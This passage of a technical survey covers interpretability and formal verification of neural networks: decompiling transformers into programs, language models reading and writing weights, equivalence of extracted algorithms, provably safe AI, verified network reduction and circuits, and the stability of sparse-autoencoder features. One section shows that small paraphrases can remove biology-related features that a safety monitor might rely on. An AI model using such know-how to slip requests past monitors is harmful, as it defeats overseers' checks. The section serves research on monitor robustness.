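They then try to replace what is left with entries from a library. A table of scores might become "k == q", which selects positions with a matching value, or "k == q − 1", which selects the previous position. An MLP might become an operation that keeps only the largest entry of a list. If no entry fits a table, they look for a simpler table with mostly zeros and whole numbers. If none fits an MLP, a person has to inspect its inputs and outputs.

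Both networks for finding the most frequent character decompiled into equivalent three-line programs. The program averages the symbols over all positions to get each symbol's share, then uses the shares directly as scores. For "abca", the shares are 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c, so the answer is a.

### The copying program

One of the networks learned to copy a string in which no symbol repeats. Apart from special rules for the markers that start, separate and end the strings, its program is:

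1. previous = aggregate(select(k = pos, q = pos, "k == q − 1"), token)
2. next = aggregate(select(k = previous, q = token, "k == q"), token)
3. output the symbol in "next", or the end marker if there is none

The table shows how the network copies "cat". It writes the symbols after the separator one at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next step.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
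|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | c | a | t | separator | c | a | t |
| Previous | none | start | c | a | t | separator | c | a |
| Output | | | | | c | a | t | end |

At position 6 the current token is c. Only position 3 has c as its previous token, and it holds a, so the program outputs a. At position 7 the same rule selects position 4, and the program outputs t. A special rule for the separator produces the first c. The program wouldn't work for "noon", because o is followed once by o and once by n.

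Interpretability researchers had already found this pattern, called an induction head, in language models, and theorists had proposed that transformers use it to copy. Here the whole program was extracted from the weights automatically.

The library entries also show symmetries. "k == q − 1" depends only on the distance between two positions, so it stays the same if we shift both by the same amount. "k == q" stays the same if we relabel the letters, so the copying program treats all letters alike. This symmetry is exact in the program but probably only approximate in the network, which learned a separate vector for each letter and each position.

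Even a perfect match gets only part of the attention. If a matching position scores 10 higher than every other position, it gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight as each of the others. Its share of the total is 99.3% with 150 positions, but only about half with 22,000. A proof that the program copies correctly would need a limit on the input length or a score that grows with that length.

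### Which networks can be decompiled?

Huang and colleagues trained small networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. A network length-generalises if it still works on the longer inputs. An earlier conjecture is that transformers length-generalise on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. Each formal language in the table is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as having balanced brackets, and the network has to predict which symbols may come next.

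| Type of task | Networks length-generalise? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

Some of the programs would have been hard to guess. One network recognises strings of balanced brackets nested at most four deep. Its attention can only compute the shares of opening and closing brackets among the symbols so far, not count them directly. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of a single bracket. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 3/5 for opening brackets, 1/5 for closing brackets and 1/5 for the start marker. The difference between the two bracket shares is twice the start marker's share, so two brackets are open and the network allows another opening bracket.

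For nesting depths of 2 and 12, the programs give opening and closing brackets different weights and are more complicated. For depth 3, decompilation failed because the network didn't work with linear layer normalisation.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold they say they chose "based on common sense". An input counts as a match only if the program agrees with the network at every position on which the network was trained. This makes the threshold fairly strict: if disagreements were independent, a program that differed from the network on one prediction in a thousand would match on only about 90% of strings with 100 predictions. But the threshold is still much weaker than exact equivalence, because it allows the program and the network to disagree on a tenth of the sampled inputs. A property verified for the program may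 therefore not hold for the network.

The paper describes the failures on networks that don't length-generalise as a "scientific insight about transformers" rather than a fault in the method. On this view, such networks use heuristics for which no short program exists.

I think the evidence supports this only in part. The program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including lengths at which a non-generalising network makes mistakes, and a short program is unlikely to reproduce those mistakes. Some of these networks could be decompiled when the program had to match them only on the training lengths. Others still couldn't, which is better evidence that they are complicated inside.

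On five formal languages, networks length-generalised but decompilation failed. The authors accept that the method can miss a short program if layer normalisation isn't close to linear or an MLP doesn't split into separate functions of its inputs. We therefore can't tell from a failure whether the network has no short program or the method missed it.

The method applies to networks built like GPT-2, which have a learned vector for each position. Most recent language models handle positions differently. The authors doubt that a whole language model could be a short program, given how varied its training data are, but think it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

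### Python programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) look for programs in language models one attention head at a time. They record which tokens a head attends to in simple children's stories, summarise the strongest connections in a prompt, and ask another language model to write a Python function that predicts the head's attention pattern from the text alone. The function is revised once, based on the examples it predicts best and worst.

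A program's score measures how closely its attention weights match those of the real head. Each weight from the program is paired with the corresponding weight from the head, and the score is the sum of the smaller weights in each pair divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%.

For about $150, this produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models. The program written for a head was rarely its best match. In GPT-2, 95.8% of heads were matched better by a program written for another head. With the best match for each head, scores averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. An appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, at 61% and 67%. BERT, which also attends to later tokens, was much harder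 to predict.

The researchers then replaced heads' attention patterns with the programs' predictions, starting with the heads the programs predicted best. Replacing 30% to 40% of heads this way had little effect on the models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

However, deleting the same heads was often just as harmless. On these questions, GPT-2 did about equally well with either method until roughly half of its heads had been replaced or deleted, and TinyLlama until about a third had. Many of the heads that are easiest to predict attend mainly to the first token and contribute little, so replacing them hardly tests the programs. The heads replaced later provide better evidence, and there the programs outperformed deletion.

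These programs explain less than a D-RASP program does. They predict where a head attends but not what it does with the information, and they leave the MLPs unchanged. They can also call spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard parsers are neural networks, so it may be hard to prove anything about even a short program.

### Asking a language model to read the weights

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post on what they called weight-space programming. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks as text and asked it to identify a network's task, fix networks that failed, or write the weights of new ones.

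The post reported no controls and, for most tasks, only one to four attempts. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the eight experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using grading rules fixed beforehand and usually three to five attempts per network. The next table shows the results for reading weights. Most of the networks differed between the two studies, so the columns don't directly compare the two models.

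| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Name the shape a network draws | 3 of 3 shapes | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Name the language of the training text | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Find the heads that copy text | exact in 3 of 3 networks | included in 15 of 15 attempts |
| Tell which of two models flatters the user | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

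The result on identifying the training language did not replicate. Claude answered "English" every time, including for networks trained on Python code and on Japanese in Latin letters. It also said every network that drew circles was drawing handwritten digits. In an extra experiment on simple control tasks, 26 of 28 answers named the same task, the one whose standard network has the same number of inputs and outputs. Claude did recognise all ten untrained networks, so it wasn't just guessing from the format.

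Claude did best at finding copying heads. It had a Python session where it could multiply weight matrices but not run the network, and in every attempt it used these products to work out which heads feed into which. D-RASP makes attention readable in a similar way. For the comparison of two models, Claude also had the table that links vectors to words, and it isn't clear whether Astra did.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested Claude, without tools, on small image classifiers. One control used a symmetry of classifiers, which work the same way when their outputs and labels are renumbered together. Ahmed moved the vehicle classes of a CIFAR-10 network to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly grouped these four outputs together, but it assumed the usual order of classes, and its interpretations of nine pairs of outputs were all wrong.

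In another test, it misidentified a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as an animal classifier, and labelled its tree output "frog". Ahmed ran most of his tests only once and doesn't claim to refute the original post. But the tests show that a correct answer about a famous dataset may come from memory of the dataset rather than from the weights.

### Writing weights is closer to compiling

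Claude was much better at writing networks than at reading them. In Kundu's replication, it wrote a network that balances a pole on a cart, using six nonzero numbers out of 4,610. The network computes

s = 1.0 · position + 1.7 · speed + 19 · angle + 3.5 · rotation speed

and pushes the cart left or right depending on the sign of s. This is a textbook controller. Every network that Claude wrote for the control tasks without trying it out was a known method of this kind.

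The repairs worked in the same way. Claude fixed a network that couldn't drive a car up a hill by adding the rule "push in the direction of motion", which raised the network's success rate from 0% to at least 99.9% in all five attempts. In nine of its ten repairs of control networks, Claude also switched off the trained neurons. These edits replace what the network learned, so we learn nothing about it from them.

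*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) finds the same for unfamiliar games, and calls the written networks "programs in network form". In 21 language-task networks released by other researchers, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. These networks look more like Tracr's output than like trained networks. The same architectures failed at the games when trained from scratch, and a single ordinary training step removed most of a written network's performance. A second replication, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), also describes the models as compiling programs into weights.

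Such networks should be easier to verify than trained ones. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) mentions a follow-up study that has checked some written decision policies with a model checker, which proves properties of a system by exploring its possible states.

Editing Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, gave the largest improvement. Astra raised its score on a set of competition maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%, and Claude raised it from 6.7% to 58.1% after trying out its edits on practice problems. The unedited model usually repeated itself until it ran out of space, but whenever it finished, its answer was right. Astra removed an internal direction linked to the repetition. Claude made the model's choice of words more random, and made the model less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to end its reasoning. Neither could improve a second model that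 rarely repeated itself, so the edits seem to have helped by reducing repetition without adding mathematical ability.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) turns these activities into 42 tasks on networks with about 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall. GPT-6.1 scored 0.568 and Claude 0.546 on the 38 tasks that both attempted. The best models can read small networks and write working controllers without running them. But they can't yet repair language models, compress networks without data, or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

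### When are two extracted algorithms the same?

Different methods or training runs may produce different programs for the same task. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, two networks learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats. The program from one network uses an MLP to record combinations of three symbols, and the program from the other uses only attention. We need a way to decide whether programs like these are different algorithms or two descriptions of the same algorithm.

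Comparing outputs isn't enough to tell whether two programs use the same algorithm. For example, we can check whether a list of three numbers from 1 to 3 is a permutation by sorting it and comparing the result with 1, 2, 3, or by looking for duplicates. Both methods always give the same answer, but most people would call them different algorithms. Comparing the code line by line is too strict, because renaming a variable or reordering two independent lines changes the text but not the method.

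Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. We can't list all such networks, so they estimate this by sampling, and they don't need to know either algorithm:

1. Take networks A and B and make variants of each by changing parts that don't matter for the task.
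2. Check whether A's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant than to B's, where "close" means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. Do the same for B.
3. Repeat this many times and count the average number of "yes" answers per round, which lies between 0 and 2.

The score, called congruity, is 1 minus the distance between the average and 1. If the two sets of networks are the same, a network is equally likely to be closer to the other network or to its own variant, so the average is 1 and the congruity is 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the average is 2 and the congruity is 0.

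A score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the sets are the same. If A's variants are nearly identical and B's are widely scattered around them, the average is also 1, because A is always closer to its own variant and B never is.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on six RASP programs that detect permutations of ten numbers, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They compiled the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between a sorting program and a counting program, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

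They then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models use one mechanism for this and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and the reason is unclear.

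The largest Pythia model tested, with 2.8 billion weights, counted as equivalent to one with 160 million. Sun and Toneva suggest that interpreting the smaller one would then be enough. That could make an explanation much easier to find, but a proof about one model wouldn't automatically apply to the other, because the score compares activations on 200 sentences, and two models can use the same algorithm but make mistakes on different inputs.

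## Guarantees for simplified stand-ins in larger models (2023 to 2026)

If we run an extracted program in place of a network, we don't have to prove that the two behave alike, only that the program is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to build the most powerful AI systems this way. Their plan has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to discover the knowledge and algorithms that a task needs.
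2. Write a formal specification of what the system must and must not do. Humans stay in charge of this step, with help from AI.
3. Turn what the network has learned into ordinary code.
4. Prove that the code meets the specification.

The hardware would check the proof and would not run any code without one. We wouldn't need to trust the AI that found the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding it. A checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

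Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn. Training uses gradients to improve a network in small steps, which isn't possible when searching through all possible programs. This advantage ends once training is over, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect ordinary code to then do the same job without being slower.

For the third step, an AI system could write down what it knows as code, as scientists do. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this may require artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that by then it may be too late. Alternatively, a second AI system could study the weights of the first. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark illustrates this with the binary adder that MIPS extracted from a recurrent network.

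### Objections and replies

Most critics concentrate on the specification. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs apply to fully specified systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules. Engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's software had no design errors, but they did not prove that the lander would land. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to make only what has been proven safe. Such a proof would need a model of what a DNA sequence does inside a human body, but in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a single, very simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life.

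The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes the similar point that if we prove a system is safe according to a model of the world, we still have to show that the model is accurate. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older version of the objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that such proofs would survive the next revision of physics.

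Omohundro replied to Dickson that known physics already covers everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have formal models of their own fields. He added that we don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because we can design new ones to be easy to verify. He also described the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure from attack by AI, for example by proving that a chip can't leak its cryptographic keys.

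The narrower goal seems much more realistic. "Nobody can log in without valid credentials" is easy to state formally, but the laws of physics don't give us a usable definition of a harmful DNA sequence.

A second objection is that much of what networks learn may not fit into code that anyone can check. *Formal Verification is Overrated* expresses doubt that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If so, people would keep using networks for those tasks, and their risks would remain. The argument that code can run as fast as a network doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that someone has already found the code.

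Tegmark predicts that the vast majority of a large language model's weights store facts rather than algorithms. If so, we could move the facts into a database and prove properties of the small part that is left. So far there is little evidence that this would work. Even on small tasks, MIPS and the decompilation into D-RASP often failed to find a program. Separating the facts also wouldn't always make the proof easier. For example, a proof that a model won't reveal how to make a toxin would have to cover what is in the database.

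If we have to keep the network, a simplified version can still stand in for it in proofs, as long as we can prove how much the two differ.

### Merging neurons with a bounded error

In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023), Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff showed how to build such a stand-in during verification. Their method starts from a set of inputs, such as all images that differ from one photo by at most 0.01 at each pixel, and bounds every neuron's output over this set. Many of these outputs hardly vary, so the method deletes those neurons and passes their ranges on to the next layer.

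For example, suppose two neurons always output between 0.98 and 1, and feed into a neuron in the next layer with weights 2 and −1. Their combined contribution is at least 2 · 0.98 − 1 = 0.96 and at most 2 · 1 − 0.98 = 1.02. We can delete both and add the interval from 0.96 to 1.02 to the next neuron's bias. Their true contribution always lies in this interval, so a safety proof for the reduced network also covers the original. But the interval can be wider than the true range. If the two neurons always had equal outputs, for instance, their contribution would stay between 0.98 and 1.

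This method lets the user choose how much error to accept, whereas lossless compression removes only neurons whose effect other parts of the network can reproduce exactly. It groups neurons whose ranges lie within a tolerance of the same value. A larger tolerance removes more neurons but makes proofs fail more often. The table shows this for a digit classifier with six layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, when each pixel can vary by 0.005. The last column counts only images that the verifier could handle with the original network.

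| Tolerance | Neurons left | Images still verified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% |

The automatic version starts with a very small network and restores neurons only when the proof fails. In the worst case it ends up with the original network.

Some digit classifiers kept only 5% to 15% of their neurons, and the verifier still succeeded on every image tested. Convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10 kept about 10% of theirs, because neighbouring pixels often have similar colours and the neurons that process them behave alike. In one convolutional digit classifier, grouping the pixels themselves reduced the input from 784 numbers to an average of 28 and the verification time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

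The reductions were smaller for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. These networks kept 61% of their neurons, and the time to verify one property fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. An earlier method had reduced the same networks to ten neurons, but its output ranges extended up to 10¹⁷ in each direction, too wide to prove anything.

A reduced network is valid only for the set of inputs it was built for, so a new photo usually needs a new reduction. It also doesn't explain how the original network works, because the merged neurons may have nothing in common except that their outputs barely change near one photo.

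### Comparing two networks

Sometimes the smaller network already exists, for example because someone has pruned a large one and retrained it. The layer-by-layer method of Teuber and colleagues can then bound the difference between the two. If the first network computes W₁x₁ + b₁ at some layer and the second computes W₂x₂ + b₂, the difference is

W₁(x₁ − x₂) + (W₁ − W₂)x₂ + (b₁ − b₂)

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two are small if the weights are similar. A ReLU can't increase the difference between two numbers, though bounding its effect tightly takes some care.

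Suppose x lies between 0 and 10, one network computes x, and the other computes 0.99x. If we bound the outputs separately, we get 0 to 10 and 0 to 9.9, so we can only conclude that the difference is between −9.9 and 10. The formula for the difference gives 0.01x, which is at most 0.1.

The median speed-up for ε-equivalence was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools and 4.5-fold in the ninth. The median speed-up over α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, was more than 300-fold on pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

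The method doesn't help with Top-1 equivalence, so Teuber and colleagues propose another property for classifiers, based on the network's confidence in its answer. This property can hold over large parts of the input space instead of only near chosen inputs. Their tool proved more than four times as many of these queries as α,β-CROWN did. The guarantee is only as useful as the confidence values, and networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

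All these speed-ups depend on the two networks having similar weights and the same number of layers. They work for pruned networks but not for most of the structured forms that researchers extract, such as formulas and programs, which have no matching layers to subtract.

### Skipping relabelled copies

A verifier can also save work by using a symmetry of the original network. Graph neural networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule whose atoms are nodes and whose bonds are connections. By design, their output doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. But a solver that searches over graphs treats each numbering as a new case, and a graph with N nodes can have up to N! distinct numberings.

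Zhang, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking*, give the solver three rules that exclude most of these copies:

1. Every node except node 0 must have a connection to a node with a lower number.
2. Node 0 must have the lowest score on some chosen function of the nodes' features.
3. The remaining nodes must be in dictionary order of their lists of neighbours.

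An example with six distinct nodes has 720 possible numberings. The first rule leaves 636, the second reduces this to 120 and the third to 4. Zhang and colleagues prove that every connected graph has at least one numbering that satisfies all the rules. Without this guarantee, the solver could miss some graphs and report a false claim as proven.

General-purpose solvers already search for symmetries, but their only input is a list of variables and constraints. One problem with four nodes has just 24 possible numberings, but the solver has to search for symmetries among 1,027 variables. The extra rules give the solver information that the network's designer already has.

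Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on molecular design, where the solver searches for the molecule with the best predicted property, and found a large improvement. They didn't test the rules on safety properties, although verification can use the same type of solver.

The rules are safe because the symmetry is exact. If a network had learned the symmetry only approximately, the proof would need an error term, as in the two-neuron example.

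### Circuits with provable guarantees

Interpretability researchers often try to simplify a network by finding a circuit, a subset of its parts that is enough to produce some behaviour. They usually test the circuit by ablating all the other parts and running the network on some examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier instead and offers three types of guarantee.

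The first guarantee, input robustness, requires the circuit's output to stay within a set tolerance of the full network's for every input in a region around the examples. The proof method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, and the verifier then bounds the difference between their outputs.

The second, patching robustness, requires the circuit to give nearly the right output on the examples for any values of the parts outside the circuit that some input in the region could produce. Setting these parts to zero is arbitrary, since they may never all be zero in practice.

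The third guarantee is that the circuit is minimal, which can mean several things. Suppose a network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the "exclusive or" of six parts:

| Part | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ^ x₂ | x₁ ^ x₂ | 0 |

Equal values cancel, so the output is x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} also outputs x₂, and removing any one part breaks it. But we can remove v₂ and v₃ together, because they cancel. We can't remove any part or group of parts from the circuit {v₂, v₄}, but it still isn't the smallest, because v₁ alone is enough.

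The basic algorithm goes through the parts one at a time and removes each one if the verifier can prove that the circuit still works without it. In general, the algorithm can stop at a circuit like {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Hadad and colleagues prove that it can't if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. They also show that, under some conditions on the regions, requiring both kinds of robustness at once ensures that adding parts never breaks a working circuit.

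The table compares circuits with proven input robustness to circuits that the same algorithm found using sampled inputs. Sizes are in neurons for the digits and in convolutional filters for the rest.

| Images | Sampled circuits that are robust | Size, sampled | Size, proven | Time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
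| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the proven circuits are robust because the algorithm removes a part only with a proof. Robustness requires only a few extra parts, but it takes much longer to compute. Finding a circuit with patching robustness took between 176 and 5,409 seconds, compared with less than a second for the sampling method. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits from standard methods had patching robustness.

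Hadad and colleagues check whether a circuit is the smallest possible by looking for small groups of parts that can't all be removed without the network failing. Every working circuit must contain at least one part from each group, which gives a lower limit on its size. Some of the circuits they found matched this limit.

These are small vision networks from verification benchmarks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. A circuit is also still a neural network, so even with a guarantee that certain parts are enough near certain images, someone still has to work out what those parts compute.

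### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

For language models, researchers usually use two kinds of replacement network. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's residual stream from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A transcoder uses the same kind of features to predict an MLP's output from its input. Another language model typically labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it, and people read the labels as an explanation of what the model is doing.

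In September 2026 Ladner and Althoff tested how stable these explanations are. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a target word in each, and changed the text before it by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all content words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They recorded the model's internal activations for each version and drew a box around them. Then they searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from those of the original sentence.

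The table shows the overlap between the two sets of features, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in at least one set, so an overlap of 0.33 means that 10 of the 20 stayed the same.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
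| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The worst layer was in GPT-2's autoencoder, where the overlap fell to 0.27 after one synonym swap and to 0.05 after rephrasing. At 0.05, only about 2 of the 20 features stayed the same.

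In one example, a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B related to biology. Within the region spanned by small changes such as "someone" to "somebody", the search found a point where all four had dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on these features could miss the request.

However, the search covers the whole box, and most points in a box don't correspond to any real sentence. The results show how the replacement networks behave near real paraphrases, so they probably overstate how much the features would change if a user reworded a request.

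### Certified error by layer

An autoencoder that always activated the same features would have perfect overlap but explain nothing, so Ladner and Althoff also bound the largest difference, in any coordinate, between the replacement network and the part of the model it imitates. Searching for inputs that make this difference large gives a lower limit, and a verifier gives an upper limit that holds for every point in the box.

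An autoencoder for a small model like GPT-2 has 24,576 features, and one for Llama has 131,072. To avoid tracking them all, the verifier first bounds each feature separately, much as in the 2023 reduction method. It then combines the layers before and after the features into one much smaller matrix. A typical query took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

For the first layer of GPT-2, the verifier proved that the autoencoder's error typically stays below 1, which is about as much as the model's residual stream can change over the same inputs. The table gives median errors for the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B.

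| Change to the text | Largest error found | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All synonyms | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Rephrased | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The error grew in later layers in all five models, and Ladner and Althoff say GPT-2's later layers are arguably too inaccurate to interpret meaningfully. Both the certified limits and the errors found by search rose, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase. GPT-2's transcoders generally had larger errors than its autoencoders, which makes sense because transcoders have to imitate a computation instead of copying their input.

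### Training with verification in mind

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2, adding a penalty on the range of errors it could make over a whole box. This reduced the median certified limit by about 90%. The new autoencoder used an average of 13.9 features per input instead of 74.4, but it reconstructed unmodified sentences slightly less well.

The limit was still high, with a median of about 50 and values above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences. Whether training helped also depended on the size of the box. The next table shows the median limits for boxes that extend equally far in every coordinate.

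| Distance in each coordinate | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Training almost tripled the limit for the smallest boxes. Retraining the autoencoder seems to trade accuracy close to the original sentence for better behaviour further away.

Training didn't make the explanation much more stable either. The verifier certifies that a feature stays in the top 20 only if fewer than 20 other features have highest possible values that reach that feature's lowest possible value. Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features passed.

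Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement network's features should change too. We therefore can't tell from the overlap alone whether the features changed because GPT-2's computation did or because the autoencoder represents a stable computation inaccurately.

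The certificates also cover only one layer at a time. Each box is based on activations recorded at that layer, and nobody has proved that the earlier layers' outputs always stay inside it. Certifying the whole model would require showing that the range of possible outputs from each block fits inside the next block's box. Otherwise small errors could compound from layer to layer, as they did in the compact proofs.

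At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging them would weaken the limits considerably. In the table above, enlarging them from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the median limit 160-fold for the original autoencoder and 191-fold for the retrained one. Ladner and Althoff suggest giving the verifier more time or retraining parts of the language model to be more robust.
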